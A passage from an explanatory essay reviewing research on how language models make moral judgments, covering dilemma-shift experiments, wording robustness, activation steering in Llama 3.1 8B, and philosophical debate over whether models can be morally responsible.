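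Choosing the best human answers gave people an advantage over the models in both experiments, so it does not explain the reversal. A bigger worry is that the philosophers did no better than anyone else. Perhaps moral philosophers are no better than other people at noticing what matters in everyday life. Or the raters may have been unable to recognise a better answer, in which case their preferences are also weaker evidence about the models. Writing style may have influenced those preferences too.

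The task was also easier than answering the neighbour's question, because asking a model to list the morally relevant features implies that there are some. The neighbour mentions the dog's barking only as a nuisance, so the chatbot has to recognise without being prompted that it matters.

However, Gemini was better than people at saying what else would be useful to know, even in the second experiment. A chatbot that missed the significance of the barking but asked when anyone had last seen the neighbour would probably still lead the woman to go inside.

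### Changing the verdict

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested whether models change their answers when the situation changes. They ran 22 models in November 2025, from small downloadable ones to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their 302 dilemmas each offer a choice between keeping and breaking a simple moral rule, such as "Do not kill". In one, a gang has kidnapped hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader.

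They then wrote up to three new versions of each dilemma, meant to make breaking the rule more attractive. In the hostage case, one version adds that killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. Another describes the hostages' terrified screams, and in the third the hostages are your own family.

Each model answered each version 60 times, across three ways of asking the question and both orders of the two options. Sauter and Schirmer measured how much more often the model chose to break the rule in the new version than in the original. If a model chose to kill the leader in 12 of 60 answers to the original and 18 of 60 when the hostages were family, the shift would be 30% − 20%, or 10 percentage points.

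Nearly all the models shifted towards breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 points. Sauter and Schirmer also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, most of them Europeans under 35, who each saw only one version of a dilemma. The average shifts, in percentage points, were as follows:

| | Benefits spelled out | Suffering described | Someone close affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.3 | 10.5 | 12.2 |
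| 15 open models | 11.1 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| 7 closed models | 9.1 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 4.7 |

The people and the models answered different numbers of dilemmas, so small differences between the rows mean little, but the order is suggestive. People responded most when the dilemma involved someone close to them, whereas most models responded most to a written statement of the benefits. This may be because the survey asked people to go with their first intuition, although GPT-5.1's results hardly changed when Sauter and Schirmer let it reason step by step before answering.

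A model could also agree with people about the original dilemmas but respond differently from them when the facts changed. GPT-5.1 agreed with the majority, or matched people's indecision, in 45% of the 20 dilemmas. But the changes that shifted its answers were almost unrelated to those that shifted people's, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.11. OpenHermes, a small model, agreed with people less often, at 35%, but its shifts matched theirs much better for two of the three kinds of change. These comparisons are rough because, with only 20 dilemmas, a correlation below about 0.45 could easily be due to chance.

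It is also unclear which shifts are improvements. Hostages are usually terrified, even if a scenario doesn't mention their screams. A model that becomes readier to kill after reading about the screams may have understood the situation better, or may just be easily swayed by vivid writing. Philosophers also disagree about whether you may break a rule for your brother that you would keep for a stranger. Sauter and Schirmer measure the size of the shifts and say it is an open question how large they should be.

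Their experiment did not include irrelevant changes, which they acknowledge as a limitation. All the new versions also favour breaking the rule. The versions about benefits and suffering are 10 to 12 words longer on average, so a model that became more permissive whenever a story got longer would seem sensitive to these factors. Length cannot be the whole explanation, since the versions about family and friends are hardly longer than the originals and most models' answers still shifted. But a better test would include changes that favour keeping the rule, such as learning that the police are about to free the hostages.

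Some individual dilemmas are more revealing than the averages. In one about whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform, some models went from never choosing the ban to always choosing it when the researchers mentioned other people's anxiety and sleepless nights. In another, a soldier has orders to stand down while civilians are in danger. The added details made people much more willing to disobey but hardly affected the models' choices. Sauter and Schirmer suspect that this comes from training models to follow instructions. If so, the models resemble the sitter who stayed in the kitchen because the baby's parents had told her to.

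### Keeping the verdict when only the words change

Sauter and Schirmer asked each question in several ways but averaged the answers, so their scores don't show whether a model's answers change with the wording. A model that always chose to kill the leader under one wording and never did under another would score the same as one that chose to kill him half the time under both.

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) gave models dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must hit one group of people or another. They made small changes to the wording of the instructions without changing the meaning. Sauter and Schirmer cite this work as evidence that trivial changes in formatting can alter a model's moral judgements.

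People's answers to survey questions also often change with the wording, and nobody concludes that those people are not moral agents. But a person who says both that she would swerve and that she wouldn't can usually see the conflict once someone points it out, and decide which answer she stands by. To compare models with people fairly, a tester would have to show a model its two answers and see whether it settles on one for a good reason or just agrees with whatever the tester seems to want.

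### Looking inside a model

Sauter and Schirmer also looked at how one model, Llama 3.1 8B, produces its shifts. As a language model processes text, it turns the text into long lists of numbers. The researchers compared these numbers for each original dilemma and its altered version, and averaged the differences, giving more weight to the cases where the model's answer had moved furthest. They did this separately for each kind of change. The result, s, is a rough record of what that kind of change does inside the model. They then added some amount of it to the model's own numbers, h, while it was reading another dilemma:

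new h = h + α × s.

They also rescaled the result to keep its size the same. The model responded more strongly to the change when α was positive and less strongly when it was negative. At −5, the average shift disappeared or reversed. The method worked on 32 dilemmas that they had not used to calculate s, and it lowered the model's scores on other tests by only 1 to 3 points.

This is some evidence that the model doesn't just look up a separate answer for each case. If it did, we wouldn't expect a record taken from one set of dilemmas to work on another. The model seems to represent something that many of the altered stories have in common. But that might only be a plea to break the rule, which a model could detect without understanding why suffering matters. The experiment also used only one fairly small model, so larger ones may work differently.

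### Sampling and choosing

These results bear most directly on claims about what machines can do. Stahl argued in 2004 that the computers of his time could not tell which of their data were relevant. As a claim about behaviour, this is no longer true. Even in the cluttered stories, raters would prefer Claude's list of relevant features to the best human list about four times in ten. A machine that could not tell what was relevant would have listed irrelevant details and lost nearly every time. Success with unpublished stories is also some evidence of the abilities on Hills's list.

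Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models still could not be responsible for anything they do:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does and answer for it.
2. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality, and it must be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that responsibility requires.
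4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to regard their actions as their own.
5. Therefore, they cannot be morally responsible.

A being has intrinsic intentionality if its thoughts mean something to the being itself. Keshet says that a person who thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken if there is no dog, whereas a thermometer that reads 22°C when it is really 15°C is merely faulty, because its reading means something only to the people who use it. He thinks a language model's words are like the thermometer's reading.

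The title of Keshet's paper refers to how models produce text. A model calculates a probability for each possible next word, or part of a word, and usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Keshet says this randomness is not choice, because a choice needs an author who stands behind it. He is surely right, and the same is true of the beads drawn at random from Menace's matchboxes.

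But this refutes only the view that a model chooses when it draws a word at random. Engineers can remove the draw by setting the model to take the most probable word every time. Sauter and Schirmer found that newer and larger models tend to give nearly the same answer to a dilemma each time, so the draw often makes little difference. If a model does anything like choosing, it more likely happens in the calculations that make one answer so much more probable than the other.

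Keshet also argues that training teaches a model only which words tend to follow which, so it never learns what any of them stand for. But the goal of training does not determine what a model learns in order to reach it. Natural selection favoured people only for leaving descendants, yet some people came to understand chess. Companies also train many models on people's ratings of their answers, as well as on predicting text. None of this shows that a model's words mean anything to it, but it makes that harder to rule out from a description of the training.

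Keshet adds that models lack control based on reasons, and the tests are relevant to this claim. A model that gives different advice when the neighbour has sent a text is responding to a reason, at least in the sense that a change in the reason changes the answer. The tests suggest that models do this unevenly. But they cannot show whether a model has intrinsic intentionality, since a being that meant what it said could give the same answers to all 302 dilemmas as one that did not. Keshet also cites research on models' errors, but these do little to support him on this point, because people often reason badly about morality and still mean what they say.

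*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) reviews early evidence on whether models can keep track of their own behaviour. Researchers have trained models to have particular habits, and the models could describe those habits when asked. Models can also sometimes recognise text they wrote earlier. Another study found that models have a limited and very unreliable ability to report on their internal states. This evidence bears on Keshet's claim that a model cannot regard its actions as its own, though describing a habit falls far short of taking responsibility for it.

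Fenoglio himself thinks no such evidence could show that a model is responsible. On his view, being able to make a commitment means holding a position among other people, who can challenge what you say and hold you to it, rather than having a skill that a test could detect. Similarly, a spectator who spots every foul in a football match cannot award a penalty, because he is not the referee. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine such a position.

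Position clearly matters for some kinds of responsibility, but people can be wrong about who deserves it. Until Parliament abolished the rule in 1925, English law presumed that a wife who committed certain crimes in her husband's presence had acted under his coercion. Wives had been able to answer for stealing all along, but the law had failed to recognise it. So people need some evidence about what a being can do to decide whether it should have the position, and tests can provide some of it.

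### Judging models only by what they do

In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) asks only whether a language model behaves reliably enough to be used where its decisions have moral consequences. He proposes ten criteria, including openness to correction, resistance to manipulation and moral imagination, and illustrates them with a driverless bus. He assumes that language models are not moral agents, and thinks that blame for what they do probably belongs to designers, companies or regulators.

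One of Brophy's criteria is context sensitivity, which he defines as the capacity to discern the morally relevant details of a situation and respond to them appropriately, without applying rules rigidly. By this standard, the models in *Discerning What Matters* did well when the relevant details had already been picked out for them, but less well otherwise. Sauter and Schirmer's results are harder to assess by this standard because they did not say which responses were appropriate. Brophy also warns against demanding too much consistency, since a good judge treats different cases differently. That warning reasonably applies to the case of the neighbour's text message, but not to a multiple-choice question in which only the order of the options changes.

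Brophy thinks it may be enough for a model to give good reasons for its decision afterwards, even if those reasons did not produce the decision. Many people would accept this in a machine that nobody blames or praises. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) similarly tests the quality of a model's moral reasoning rather than just its verdict.

But even someone who cares only about behaviour has a reason to find out what caused it. Suppose the bus stops for a child who is about to step off the kerb, and explains that a child's safety matters more than the timetable. If it actually stopped because of her red coat, it may not stop for a child in a blue one.
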